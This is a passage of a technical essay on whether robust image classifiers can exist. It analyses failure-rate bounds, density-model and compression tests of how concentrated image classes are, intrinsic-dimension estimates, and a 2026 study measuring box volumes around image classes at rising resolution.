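| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 10.98% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% | 21.81% |

With about six times as many images, the rate more than doubles at ε = 2 but rises by only a quarter at ε = 3. So the relative error is largest where the rate is close to zero, as it is for CIFAR-10 at the usual attack sizes.

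The minimum failure rate of 10.98% on about 18,000 training images implies, with 95% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality, that every classifier fails on at least about 10% of all such digits at ε = 3 (own calculation). An ε of 3 is a change of about 27 levels per value, so the result does not rule out robustness to much smaller changes.

A rate of zero is much less informative. None of Yang and colleagues' 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062 of a training image with a different label, so with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of new images do (own calculation). If each set S_k consists of the training images of class k, η is therefore tiny, but δ is close to 1.

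Larger sets around the training images would help only if new images were close to old ones. If a classifier is right about every training image after changes of up to ε + t, it is also right, after changes of up to ε, about any new image within t of a training image of the same class. For the CIFAR-10 training images, ε + t can be just below 0.106 under ℓ∞ attacks, so with ε = 0.031, t can be just below 0.075. But the random-label experiment implies that a new image is, on average, about 0.47 from the nearest training image of any class (own calculation), so the guarantee applies to few new images.

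In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) extended the bounds to other measures of a classifier's performance, including cross-entropy, which most networks are trained to minimize. These bounds still depend on the sample. For a finite sample, calculating them is a convex optimization problem, and ignoring large groups of classes still gives a valid bound.

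*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example in which the lowest failure rate is one third for every distribution in a sequence but has a different value for their limit. A similar jump occurs with two classes of one image each, where the lowest failure rate is zero if the images are slightly more than 2ε apart but 50% if they are exactly 2ε apart (own calculation). Even a sample that resembles the distribution very closely can therefore give the wrong failure rate at a particular ε.

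### What trained networks achieve on separated samples

Yang and colleagues tested whether neural networks can use the separation between classes in a sample. They trained networks with access to the test images, which is normally forbidden, and attacked them with perturbations of the usual sizes. Under attack, the networks correctly classified 99.98% of the MNIST test images, 99.90% of the SVHN images and 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 images. Standard networks can therefore represent classifiers that are robust on nearly the entire sample.

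Without access to the test images, by contrast, a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples withstood the attack on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. One explanation is that many classifiers fit the training images robustly, and training produced one that does not work well on new images. Another is that new images of different classes are much closer together than the sampled ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) favours the first explanation: "we just struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well". The distances between sampled images are compatible with either explanation.

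Under larger Euclidean attacks, networks fail even on the images they were trained on. Dai and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At an attack size where the lowest possible failure rate is close to zero, the network failed on about 60% of these images, while guessing would fail on 67%. Larger networks helped noticeably only at ε = 1. At ε = 3, leaving out the images that even the best classifier could not fully protect raised the failure rate from 57% to 64%. All these rates are for training images, so differences between training images and new ones cannot explain them.

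## Density models, compression and intrinsic dimension

Distances between sampled images do not show how much of the cube a class fills, so localization must be measured separately. Unlike strong localization, it can be validly tested with only held-out images and a density model, which assigns a probability density to every possible image. The test can miss localization, but it can give a false positive only through sampling error.

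### Bounding volume with a density model

Let p be any probability density on the cube, and let S be the set of pictures for which log p is at least t, using natural logarithms. Since p is at least exp(t) throughout S and S has probability at most 1, the volume of S is at most exp(−t) (own calculation, like the rest of this subsection). For t = an, this is the volume bound required for localization at rate a with C = 1.

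The share of held-out images that fall in S estimates the probability that the real distribution assigns to S, so the argument is valid even if p describes photographs poorly. With 50,000 held-out images, this estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of values n. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the same margin holds for all thresholds at once, so we may choose t after looking at the results.

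A bad model can make the test miss localization but can't make it falsely detect localization. The uniform density has log p = 0 everywhere, so it gives no evidence of localization, and a density concentrated on the wrong pictures produces tiny sets that contain no held-out images. A failed test is therefore no evidence against localization. In the earlier example of points scattered at random through half the cube, the test would miss the localization with any model built without access to the points.

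The same approach does not extend to strong localization, because we would also have to know whether each truck picture lies within 2ε of the set for dogs. As with other sets defined by a network, no search is guaranteed to find the point in the set nearest to a given picture.

### Compressors and the 8-bit scale

A lossless compressor can replace the density model. If no code is the beginning of another, at most 2^L images have codes of L bits or fewer. An 8-bit image has 256 levels per value, so we can let each image stand for a small cell with sides of 1/256. The 2^(8n) cells fill the cube exactly, and the images with codes of at most L bits fill at most 2^(L − 8n) of it. They are therefore localized at the rate

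(8 − L/n) · ln 2.

Photographs need very little compression to meet the requirement for a robust classifier. At 64 × 64 pixels and m = 0.0001, nearly all the images in every class, except possibly one class, must lie in a volume of about 0.003. An uncompressed colour image of this size takes 98,304 bits, and a compressor that saves 9 of them on nearly every image proves that the volume is small enough (own calculation). The compressor must be chosen before the test images, because one that stores the test images in its own program could give them very short codes without compressing new photographs.

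The 8-bit scale matters because stored images have no volume. A density model could raise log p without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on the 256 levels, and the test would measure the rounding of the values instead of the photographs. Adding uniform noise to spread each image over its cell prevents this. The noise typically moves a 64 × 64 colour image by 0.125, compared with 1.11 for a perturbation with m = 0.0001, so it hardly changes the classification problem. It also caps the rate at 8 · ln 2 ≈ 5.5, which a class reaches only if it consists of a single image (own calculation).

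### A density model of ImageNet

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate log p for ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The model averages 3.36 bits per value on colour test images. The compressor formula converts this to a rate of 3.2, about 10,000 times the 0.0003 that a robust classifier requires at m = 0.0001.

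However, the volume bound requires a total probability of exactly 1, and Guth and colleagues achieve this only approximately. Their network takes an image with added Gaussian noise, along with the noise variance, and estimates −log p for images at that noise level. Training matches two derivatives of this estimate to the data. The derivative with respect to the image must predict the added noise, as in diffusion models. Matching the derivative with respect to the variance keeps the total probability constant across noise levels. At the highest noise level, the noisy images are almost Gaussian, which fixes the remaining constant.

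This works only if the derivatives are right everywhere, but Guth and colleagues point out that training does not control the network's output far from the data. If the total probability is Z instead of 1, the volume bound becomes Z·exp(−t). Z would have to be exponentially large in n to change the conclusion, but such an error is possible in thousands of dimensions.

Other models on the same benchmark do not depend on this approximation. PixelCNN, Glow and TarFlow are exactly normalized. The variational diffusion model (VDM) gives a lower bound on log p. This bound is also valid for the test, because using it can only make the set S smaller. The table shows the averages that Guth and colleagues list and the rate the formula gives for each (own calculation).

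| Model | How it gives log p | Bits per value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | exactly | 3.81 | 2.9 |
| PixelCNN | exactly | 3.57 | 3.1 |
| VDM | lower limit | 3.40 | 3.2 |
| Guth and colleagues | estimate | 3.36 | 3.2 |
| TarFlow | exactly | 2.99 | 3.5 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The two versions of ImageNet at this resolution differ by about 0.3 bits per value, and the treatment of the 256 levels accounts for another 0.1 to 0.5 bits. A difference of 0.5 bits changes the rate by 0.35, so the averages would still be far above the requirement.

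Guth and colleagues also tested whether the log p estimated for an individual image depends on the training data. They split the training set in half, trained a separate network on images from each half, and compared the two networks' values for each image. With 10 or 100 training images the values differed widely, but with 100,000 they matched for almost every image. High-probability images required more training data than low-probability ones before the values matched.

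The agreement between the two networks makes it unlikely that the values are due to the particular sample, but both networks could share the same bias, as Guth and colleagues acknowledge. The localization test is valid without this agreement, because a normalized model gives valid bounds even if its values are inaccurate. Agreement matters when interpreting log p as the actual log density of photographs.

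### Why the average is not enough

An average code length gives only a loose bound on how many images a small set contains. PixelCNN's average of 3.57 bits implies only that at most 45% of images need 8 bits or more, because code lengths cannot be negative (own calculation). In principle, 44% of photographs could be incompressible while the rest take almost no space. The test therefore needs the distribution of log p over held-out images.

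Guth and colleagues report this distribution for a greyscale version of their model, with n = 4,096. They measure log p in decibels per value, so an increase of 10 decibels multiplies the density by 10 for each value, or by 10^4096 in total. The uniform density is 0 decibels on this scale. The 50,000 test images average 11.4 decibels, with a range of 34.4, so the densest image has about 10^14,000 times the density of the least dense. Low-density images still appear in the test set because far more possible images have low density.

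High-density images show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds, while low-density images are full of fine texture. Changing an image's brightness has little effect on its density, but raising its contrast lowers the density. The distribution closely follows a Gumbel distribution with location 9.57 and scale 3.17, from which we can calculate the rate for any share of images (own calculation).

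| Share of images in the set | Lowest log p in the set (decibels per value) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Guth and colleagues infer from the average that natural images occupy about 10^(−1.14n) of the cube. But the set with that volume bound contains only 43% of the images. The bound for a set containing 99% of them is about 10^2,700 times as large.

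If the model and the Gumbel fit were exactly right, no other set could have a much higher rate. Any set that holds 99% of the probability must include at least half of the 2% of images with the lowest density. These images have a density of at most 5.2 decibels per value, so the set needs enough volume to hold 1% of the probability at that density, and its rate cannot exceed 1.21 (own calculation). The true rate for 99% of greyscale ImageNet pictures would then lie between 1.09 and 1.21.

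These figures describe all the classes together. A set that holds 99.9% of all images could still miss one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes completely, and classes with a lot of fine texture are the most likely to be missed. The test data contain an average of 50 images per class. If all 50 of a class's test images fall in the set, then at 95% confidence the set misses at most 5.8% of that class (own calculation).

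In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) extended the method to noise that is correlated between pixels and trained a model on 192 × 192 pixel cat pictures. The test could therefore also be run at higher resolutions, though this model sets its constant in the same approximate way.

### What this degree of localization implies

At a rate of 1.1, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing for mean squared errors below about 0.35 (own calculation). An attacker allowed a mean squared error of 0.25 can defeat any classifier by turning every picture into the same uniform grey. So if the density estimates are roughly right, the bound guarantees nothing for ImageNet photographs at any perturbation size where robustness is possible.

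That conclusion does not depend on a few unusually dense images, even though U is the highest density anywhere. The proof also works when restricted to images whose density is below some level. At m = 0.0001, it would apply to images with log p below about 0.0014 decibels per value. In the Gumbel fit, roughly one image in a billion has a density that low (own calculation).

Localization alone does not show that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also be far apart, which is hard to show using sets defined by high density. Fading a photograph towards grey raises its density, so Guth and colleagues conclude that a path of high-density images connects any two pictures through a uniform one. If separate models of dogs and trucks behave the same way, both high-density sets will contain nearly grey pictures and will meet there. Strong localization is compatible with this as long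 as few real photographs lie near the meeting point, but someone would have to check that.

Density estimates are not precise enough to assign labels either. Guth and colleagues estimate their model's error at about 0.1 decibels per value. This changes the rate by only 0.02, but it changes the density of a whole greyscale picture by a factor of 10^41 (own calculation). A classifier that chose the class with the highest estimated density could therefore easily be wrong. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) shows that even a nearly perfect density model for each class might not reject adversarial examples. The paper's models were robust on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

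### Robustness bounds from generative models

Before normalized densities of this quality were available, several groups studied the distribution of images through generators. A generator is a network that turns a short list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a generator g produces all images from normally distributed latent vectors. It also assumes that g is smooth, meaning that latent vectors a distance s apart produce images at most ω(s) apart, for some increasing function ω.

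Their proof applies concentration of measure to the latent vectors instead of the images. Suppose that no class has more than half the probability. For any class, the latent vectors that lead to a different label then hold at least half the probability, and expanding this set by s covers nearly all the rest. Since a latent step of length s changes the image by at most ω(s), a change of that size alters the label for at least a share

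1 − √(π/2) · exp(−s²/2)

of the images. For s = 2 this is 83%. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L, a change of length 2L is therefore enough for 83% of images, whatever the classifier.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated ω for the generators of generative adversarial networks (GANs) with 100 latent numbers. A GAN's generator is trained alongside a second network that learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. For CIFAR-10, the bound implies that changes of at most 10% of an image's typical length can alter any classifier's answer on a quarter of the images. Attacks on a network trained with adversarial examples needed changes of only 0.2%. For SVHN, the bound was 36%, and the attacks needed between 0.4% and 1.4%. The bounds therefore don't rule out classifiers far more robust than those tested.

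The smoothness assumption largely settles the question of separation in advance. If g is continuous, the latent path from a dog to a truck produces a continuous series of pictures, and any classifier's label must change somewhere along it. Fawzi and colleagues allow ω(0) to be positive, so g can jump between classes, but this weakens the bound. They conclude that if human vision is robust, no smooth generator with very many latent dimensions can describe natural images. Their generators with 100 latent dimensions do not conflict with human robustness.

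They also prove that any classifier robust to changes from one generated image to another can be converted into one robust to all changes up to half as large. The new classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for that image. The factor of two comes from the triangle inequality, as does the 2ε in strong localization.

The 2020 paper *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* replaces the single generator with one for each class, so the classes no longer have to border each other. It assumes only that each generator is locally smooth, meaning that for nearly all latent vectors, a step of up to 0.5 changes the image by at most L times the length of the step. Like the concentration function h, the resulting bound applies only to classifiers that already make errors.

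To estimate L, the experiment compared each of 1,000 latent vectors with 2,000 others nearby and recorded how much the pictures changed. L was typically 8 to 10 for generated MNIST digits and 10 to 15 for generated pictures from ten ImageNet classes. It was 27 for a single generator of all the digits, which also has to cover the changes from one digit to another. With L at 27, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues gives no guarantee for ε below 3.

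For the ImageNet classes at ε = 2, or about 9 levels per value at 32 × 32 pixels, a classifier with a 15% error rate could be robust on at most 81.8% of images. The best trained network reached 49.1%. Without an attacker the limit would be 85%, so concentration of measure accounts for only about 3 percentage points. The real effect may be even smaller, because the sampling can only underestimate L, which makes the calculated limit too low. The result does not show that any classifier reaches this limit.

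The trained networks were also much more robust to attacks confined to generated images than to unrestricted attacks. This suggests that many adversarial examples lie outside the set of images the generators can produce. However, the restricted attack has to search through latent vectors, which is harder, so it may have missed adversarial examples.

Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, used GANs to estimate density instead of robustness. They assumed that the generator is differentiable and maps different latent vectors to different pictures, but set no limit on how much it stretches distances. Where the generator spreads a small region of latent vectors over a larger area, the density falls in proportion, and they calculated this from the generator's derivatives. They then trained a second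 network to predict log density directly from a picture.

The density estimates varied enormously between images. On MNIST, the images with the highest density all showed the digit 1, even when the GAN was trained without any 1s. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 gave MNIST digits higher densities than most CIFAR-10 images, although it almost never generates digit-like images. Krusinga and colleagues explain that the regions containing such images have so little volume that they hold very little probability despite their high density. A high value of U can therefore come from images that hardly ever occur, which is another reason to measure how many held-out images a set contains.

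These densities cannot be used in the localization test because they measure probability per unit of area on a 100-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the cube. A test based on such a surface has to give it some thickness.

### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe its images, if they lie on a smooth surface inside the cube. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between neighbouring images. On a surface with d dimensions, the number of images within a small distance r grows in proportion to r^d, so the larger d is, the less the distances to the nearest few neighbours differ. If T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, the average of log(T_k/T_j) over all j below k is about 1/d, so its inverse estimates d.

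| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated dimension, for k from 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

The method assumes that the density is nearly constant among the neighbours used, which may not be true for photographs. As a check, Pope and colleagues generated pictures of dogs with a GAN in which only 10 latent numbers could vary, and the estimates were close to 10. This validates the method for low dimensions, but does not show that its estimate would be high if the true dimension were high.

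Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that intrinsic dimension estimators underestimate the true value by more as the dimension rises. They also find that the estimates often increase from one layer of a neural network to the next, even though a layer that stretches distances by a bounded factor cannot raise the true dimension.

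The bias can be calculated for 50,000 points spread evenly over the cube with n = 3,072 (own calculation). The squared distances from one point to the others average about 512, with a standard deviation of 10.1. The 20th nearest neighbour lies about 3.35 standard deviations below the average, and the 19 closer ones are typically another 0.26 standard deviations below that. The average of log(T_k/T_j) is then about 0.0028, which gives an estimated dimension of 360 instead of 3,072. So the estimates for photographs may be much too low, but an estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 is still clear evidence that the images are not spread evenly.

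Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, applied the same estimator to each class separately. The estimated dimension varied widely between classes in every dataset they examined except SVHN. They argue that images lie on several disconnected surfaces of different dimensions, roughly one for each class.

Brown and colleagues' evidence for disconnected surfaces comes from generators. A continuous generator can only produce a connected set of images, so if the classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should do better than a single one. They compared the two approaches using the same total computation and a standard image-quality score in which lower is better. On CIFAR-10, with one type of generator, the single generator scored 146.7 and the separate ones scored 133.3. Splitting the images at random instead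 of by class gave 154.7, so having more networks does not explain the improvement. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images per class.

This supports the idea that photographs of different classes do not blend into one another. But separate generators could also do better if there were only a few images between classes. Even disconnected surfaces could be closer together than 2ε, and the experiment does not measure the distance between them.

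### The volume around a low-dimensional surface

A surface with fewer than n dimensions has no volume, so images that lay exactly on one would be localized at every rate. Real photographs contain noise, and the relevant set is a tube that includes all points within some distance ρ of the surface. If the surface has d dimensions and area A, and does not bend too sharply, the volume of the tube is about A times the volume of a ball of radius ρ in the remaining n − d dimensions. Let s = ρ/√n be the thickness per value. For d much smaller than n, the rate is then approximately

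ln(1/(4.13 s)) − (ln A)/n

I calculated this myself, like the rest of this subsection. The first term is 3.2 for s = 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, and 0.9 for s = 0.1.

The rate depends mainly on how thick the tube must be to contain new photographs, which estimates of intrinsic dimension do not measure. The dimension itself has little effect. For ImageNet at full resolution, raising d from 43 to 430 lowers the rate by less than 0.01, and even an area of 10^1000 lowers it by only 0.015.

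Held-out images could provide this number when the surface is explicit. For example, a generator might have 100 latent numbers and never stretch distances by more than a factor of 15, and nearly every held-out CIFAR-10 image might lie within s = 0.05 of some generated picture. A finite grid of latent vectors would then give a set of balls that covers all these images, and adding up their volumes would prove a rate of about 1.2. Like the density test, this test is valid however badly the generator represents photographs. But the limit on stretching must be proved, and the sampled values of L described above give only a lower bound on the maximum stretch.

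### Dimension depends on scale

Guth and colleagues found that natural images have a much less uniform structure than a surface with a few dozen dimensions. To measure the dimension around an image, they added noise of variance t to each pixel value, used their network to remove as much of the noise as possible, and divided the remaining squared error by t. If nearby images form a flat surface with d dimensions, the network can remove all the noise except the part along the surface, so the result is d.

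At noise variances from 10^−9 to 10^−2, the estimated dimensions of different images covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Simple images had few dimensions even at small scales. Finely textured images had nearly all 4,096 even at fairly large scales, so at those scales they do not lie near any low-dimensional surface. The estimates at the smallest variances mean little, because rounding pixel values to 256 levels limits the resolution to about 10^−5.

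The low estimates of Pope and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this, because they describe a larger scale. Dai and colleagues found that the nearest image of another class in CIFAR-10 is on average at least 8.2 away. Noise with a variance of about 0.02 moves an image that far (own calculation). Neighbours of the same class may be somewhat closer, but 50,000 images are too few to show the structure at much smaller distances. The dimension measured by Guth and colleagues also falls towards zero at large noise variances.

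An attacker with m = 0.0001 works at a much smaller scale, equivalent to a noise variance of 0.0001, where the dimension depends strongly on the image. The density estimates also imply that photographs fill far more than a thin layer at this scale. A rate of 1.1, the figure for 99% of greyscale ImageNet pictures, corresponds to a tube about 21 levels thick per value, roughly eight times the size of the attack (own calculation).

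## Boxes around image classes at rising resolution

The ImageNet density estimates describe pictures of a single size, so they cannot show whether a class takes up a smaller share of the cube as resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this in 2026, in the most direct test of localization so far. They put a box around each class at several resolutions and computed its volume, then attacked 192 networks trained on the same kinds of pictures. As resolution rose, the boxes shrank quickly and the networks became easier to fool. Both results need careful interpretation, because a box fitted to a sample can miss most new images, and a network's weakness may have a cause other than the images.

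### Enlarged digits

The idea of changing the resolution while keeping the pictures the same goes back to Shafahi and colleagues, who enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block. To prove that enlargement does not change the best possible robustness, measured by mean squared error, they convert classifiers for one size into classifiers for the other.

Anyone with a classifier for large digits can use it on small ones by enlarging them first. Enlarging turns a change of length ε into one of length bε, because each squared change now counts b² times. So if an attack of size ε defeats every classifier of small digits, an attack of size bε defeats every classifier of large ones. A classifier for small digits can also be used on large ones if each block is first replaced with its average. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so averaging shrinks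 a change of length bε to at most ε. The large digits are therefore at least as easy to classify robustly as the small ones.

Networks trained in the ordinary way, by contrast, were far easier to fool on enlarged digits than on the originals. After adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, the perturbation needed to fool the networks doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. The networks also switched abruptly from robust to vulnerable at a critical perturbation size. Shafahi and colleagues therefore suspected that the networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling is weak evidence for this, because a mediocre classifier that first averages each block of pixels would show it too.

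Enlarging a digit adds no detail, but photographs usually have more detail at higher resolution. The MNIST experiment therefore cannot show how the volume of a class of photographs changes with resolution.

### Three datasets

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large pictures and shrank them, so that the content stayed the same while n changed. They built three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes of 300. Some show single seeds and others show piles.
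- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes, with 500 of each.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images. The classes are the ten image generators that made them, such as Midjourney and Firefly, and all ten worked from the same 100 text prompts.

In ResynthDB, unlike in ordinary image classification, pictures from different classes can show the same scene, so a classifier has to rely on faint traces of the generator. Nobody knows whether people can classify images this way, let alone robustly, so the argument that human vision proves robustness is possible does not apply to ResynthDB.

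### Measuring the volume of a class

The simplest box around a class has sides parallel to the axes of the cube, but it wastes a great deal of space. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so images cluster along diagonals. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore aligned the box with the principal components of the class, which are perpendicular to one another. Each side runs from the smallest to the largest value found along its direction. The volume is the product of the n side lengths, and the rate is

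λ = −ln(volume) / n.

If the box held the entire class, the class would be localized at rate λ with C = 1. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is exp(−λ).

This requires more images than there are values in each image. With fewer, the images do not vary in some directions, so the volume is zero. At 96 × 96 pixels, n is 27,648, far more than the number of images in any class. The researchers therefore made 100 altered copies of each VegSeed picture, 60 of each Food-30 picture and 36 of each ResynthDB picture, which gave at least 30,000 images per class. The alterations included flips, rotations, cropping, filtering and JPEG compression. For each dataset as a whole, they drew 35,000 images at random from the enlarged set, fitted a box, and averaged λ over ten such draws.

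| λ | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole dataset | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole dataset | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

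Pizza at 32 × 32 has the lowest λ of any class, 0.66, which is still about 2,000 times the 0.0003 that a robust classifier requires at m = 0.0001. For VegSeed, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 at the lowest resolution to 0.054 (about 14 levels) at the highest. Because λ rises with resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the volume may fall faster than exponentially with n.

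### How many new images the box misses

The researchers set the missing mass δ to 0 because the box contains every image used to build it. They call this conservative, since a set allowed to leave out some images could be smaller. This is true only for the images used to build the box, and any finite sample also fits in a set of zero volume. The class is localized in the box only if the box also contains new images from that class.

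A simple case shows how many it might hold (own calculation, like the rest of this subsection). Suppose that the axes are fixed in advance and the N images are independent. Along any one axis, a new image is equally likely to take each of the N + 1 possible ranks, so it falls outside the range of the others with probability 2/(N + 1). If the positions along different axes are also independent, the chance that the new image falls inside the box is

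(1 − 2/(N + 1))ⁿ ≈ exp(−2n/N).

If the axes are independent, a box built from N = 30,000 images should hold 81% of new images at 32 × 32, 63% at 48 × 48, 44% at 64 × 64 and 16% at 96 × 96. Holding 99% would take about 200 images per value, or 5.5 million for each class at 96 × 96. Without independence, the box is guaranteed only to miss no more than a share 2n/(N + 1) of new images on average. This bound is 20% at 32 × 32 but exceeds 100% at 96 × 96, where it guarantees nothing.

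Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, found a similar effect for the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training images. They used a random linear projection to reduce CIFAR images to a few dimensions. The hull of the 50,000 training images contained 89% of the test images in 10 dimensions, 41% in 20 and 15% in 30. A box around the training images contains their hull, so it captures at least as many test images. To keep capturing new images as the dimension n grows, the box needs a sample that grows in proportion to n, while the hull needs one that grows exponentially if the points are spread evenly over a ball.

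### Directions that look too narrow

The same images determined both the principal components and the side lengths, so the actual axes were not fixed in advance. When n is close to N, some directions look narrow by chance, and principal component analysis finds them.

For independent, normally distributed data with the same true variance in every direction, the size of this effect can be calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law for the variances of a random sample (own calculation). With n = 27,648 and N = 30,000, the sample's standard deviation along its narrowest direction is about 4% of the true value. The box extends about 4.1 sample standard deviations to each side of the centre. Along the narrowest direction, this is 0.16 true standard deviations, a range that contains only 13% of new points. In about 3,500 directions, the box's range contains at most 70% of new points, so the chance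 that a new point falls inside the whole box is below 10^−500. At 32 × 32 the effect is much weaker, and roughly one new point in five falls inside.

The narrow directions also make the measured volume too small. Cai, Liang and Zhou (2013), in *Law of Log Determinant of Sample Covariance Matrix*, calculated how far the log determinant of a sample's covariance matrix tends to fall below the true one for normal data. Apart from a constant, this determinant is the square of the box's volume. The average error is approximately

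ln(1 − 1/N) + ln(1 − 2/N) + … + ln(1 − n/N).

Half of this sum, divided by n, is the error in the log volume per value. It adds 0.03 to λ at 32 × 32, 0.06 at 48 × 48, 0.12 at 64 × 64 and 0.39 at 96 × 96 (own calculation, like the rest of this subsection). The measured rises in λ from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 are between 1.42 and 2.11, and sampling error accounts for 0.36 of each.

Independent samples of pure static, spread evenly over the cube, are a useful control. Their box along random directions would extend far beyond the cube, giving λ ≈ −0.84 at 32 × 32 and −0.47 at 96 × 96. By this measure, static would not count as localized, but it would appear more localized as the resolution rises.

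The comparison between single classes and whole datasets has a similar flaw, because the boxes used 30,000 images for single classes and 35,000 for whole datasets. At 96 × 96, the error is therefore 0.39 for single classes and 0.29 for whole datasets, which accounts for 0.10 of the 0.41 gap between the average Food-30 class and the whole dataset. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that λ for whole datasets varied by only 0.005 to 0.015 between draws, but that variation does not reflect the error, because all draws of the same size share it.

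For independent normal data, a valid box would not have to be much larger. At 96 × 96, restoring the true width along each direction lowers λ by 0.39, and lengthening the sides to hold 99% of new points lowers it by another 0.21. The total of 0.60 is less than the reduction from doubling every side, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at any resolution. Doubling every side would not itself produce a valid box, because the narrowest directions need a 25-fold increase while most need far less. Even after subtracting 0.69, the average classes at 96 × 96 would have rates between 1.6 and 2.2.

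### Copies of a few hundred originals

These corrections assume 30,000 independent images, but each VegSeed class has only 300 originals, which differ from one another in at most 299 independent directions. At 96 × 96, the originals therefore do not vary in at least 98.9% of the directions, and the box's width there comes entirely from the altered copies. For Food-30, with 500 originals per class, the share is 98.2% (own calculation). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the copies as a numerical device that makes the volume computable, not as an attempt to sample the true class faithfully, but the volume they computed depends mostly on these copies.

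The copies probably make the box too narrow. Filtering and JPEG compression tend to remove fine detail, and a new photograph of a seed has grain and texture that no copy of an old one contains. Fine detail matters more as the resolution rises, because most of the added directions describe differences between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives a hint of this (own calculation). Doubling the resolution replaces each pixel with four, which amount to one average and three differences. If the differences were equally large at every resolution, as they roughly are in natural scenes, λ would level off. For Food-30, however, the typical side length falls from about 0.14 along the directions added between 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 to 0.06 along those added between 48 × 48 and 96 × 96. Sampling error explains part of this drop. The rest could come from soft photographs or from how the researchers made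 the copies, and the published values are not enough to distinguish these two causes.

The researchers could easily have tested the box directly by leaving some original photographs out of both the box and the copying, then counting how many fell inside. If they had left out 30 photographs from a VegSeed class, a tenth of the total, and all 30 had fallen inside, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that the box misses at most 9.5% of the class (own calculation).

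The classes are still very likely to be localized. For the average VegSeed class at 96 × 96, every side of the box could be 18 times as long before the volume reached 1. The density test on held-out ImageNet pictures, which has none of these problems, also gave a rate of about 1.1 for 99% of greyscale images at 64 × 64. The rise of λ with resolution is much less certain, since sampling error and the copies both push it in the same direction. The boxes also contain no information about the distance between classes.

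### The Shafahi bound with measured volumes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used λ to check whether the bound of Shafahi and colleagues applies to their classes. If a class lies entirely inside its box, its highest density U is at least exp(λn). Putting this value into the bound gives

1 − exp(−n(πm − λ)) / (2π√(nm)).

This expression is the highest value that the Shafahi bound can take, because U may be larger than exp(λn), and a larger U makes the bound smaller. The paper wrongly presents it as a lower bound on the probability that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example. The highest value is enough for the paper's purpose, because if it is below zero, the bound guarantees nothing. For the average Food-30 class at 64 × 64, λ is 1.53 while πm is 0.0003 at m = 0.0001, so the expression is far below zero.

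The missing mass hardly affects this calculation, because U is still at least q·exp(λn) if the box holds only a share q of the class. For the average Food-30 class at 96 × 96, even q = 10^−500 would leave U above 10^26,000 (own calculation). However, the proof of the bound also works for the part of a class that lies outside the dense region. A box that holds very few images would therefore show that the printed formula is useless, but not that the argument behind it does not apply to most images. That second conclusion depends on the share of new images inside the box.

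### Attacks on 192 networks

Since the bound gives no information about these classes, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested directly whether higher resolution makes networks more vulnerable. They trained each network at a single resolution, either 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 or 400 × 400 pixels.

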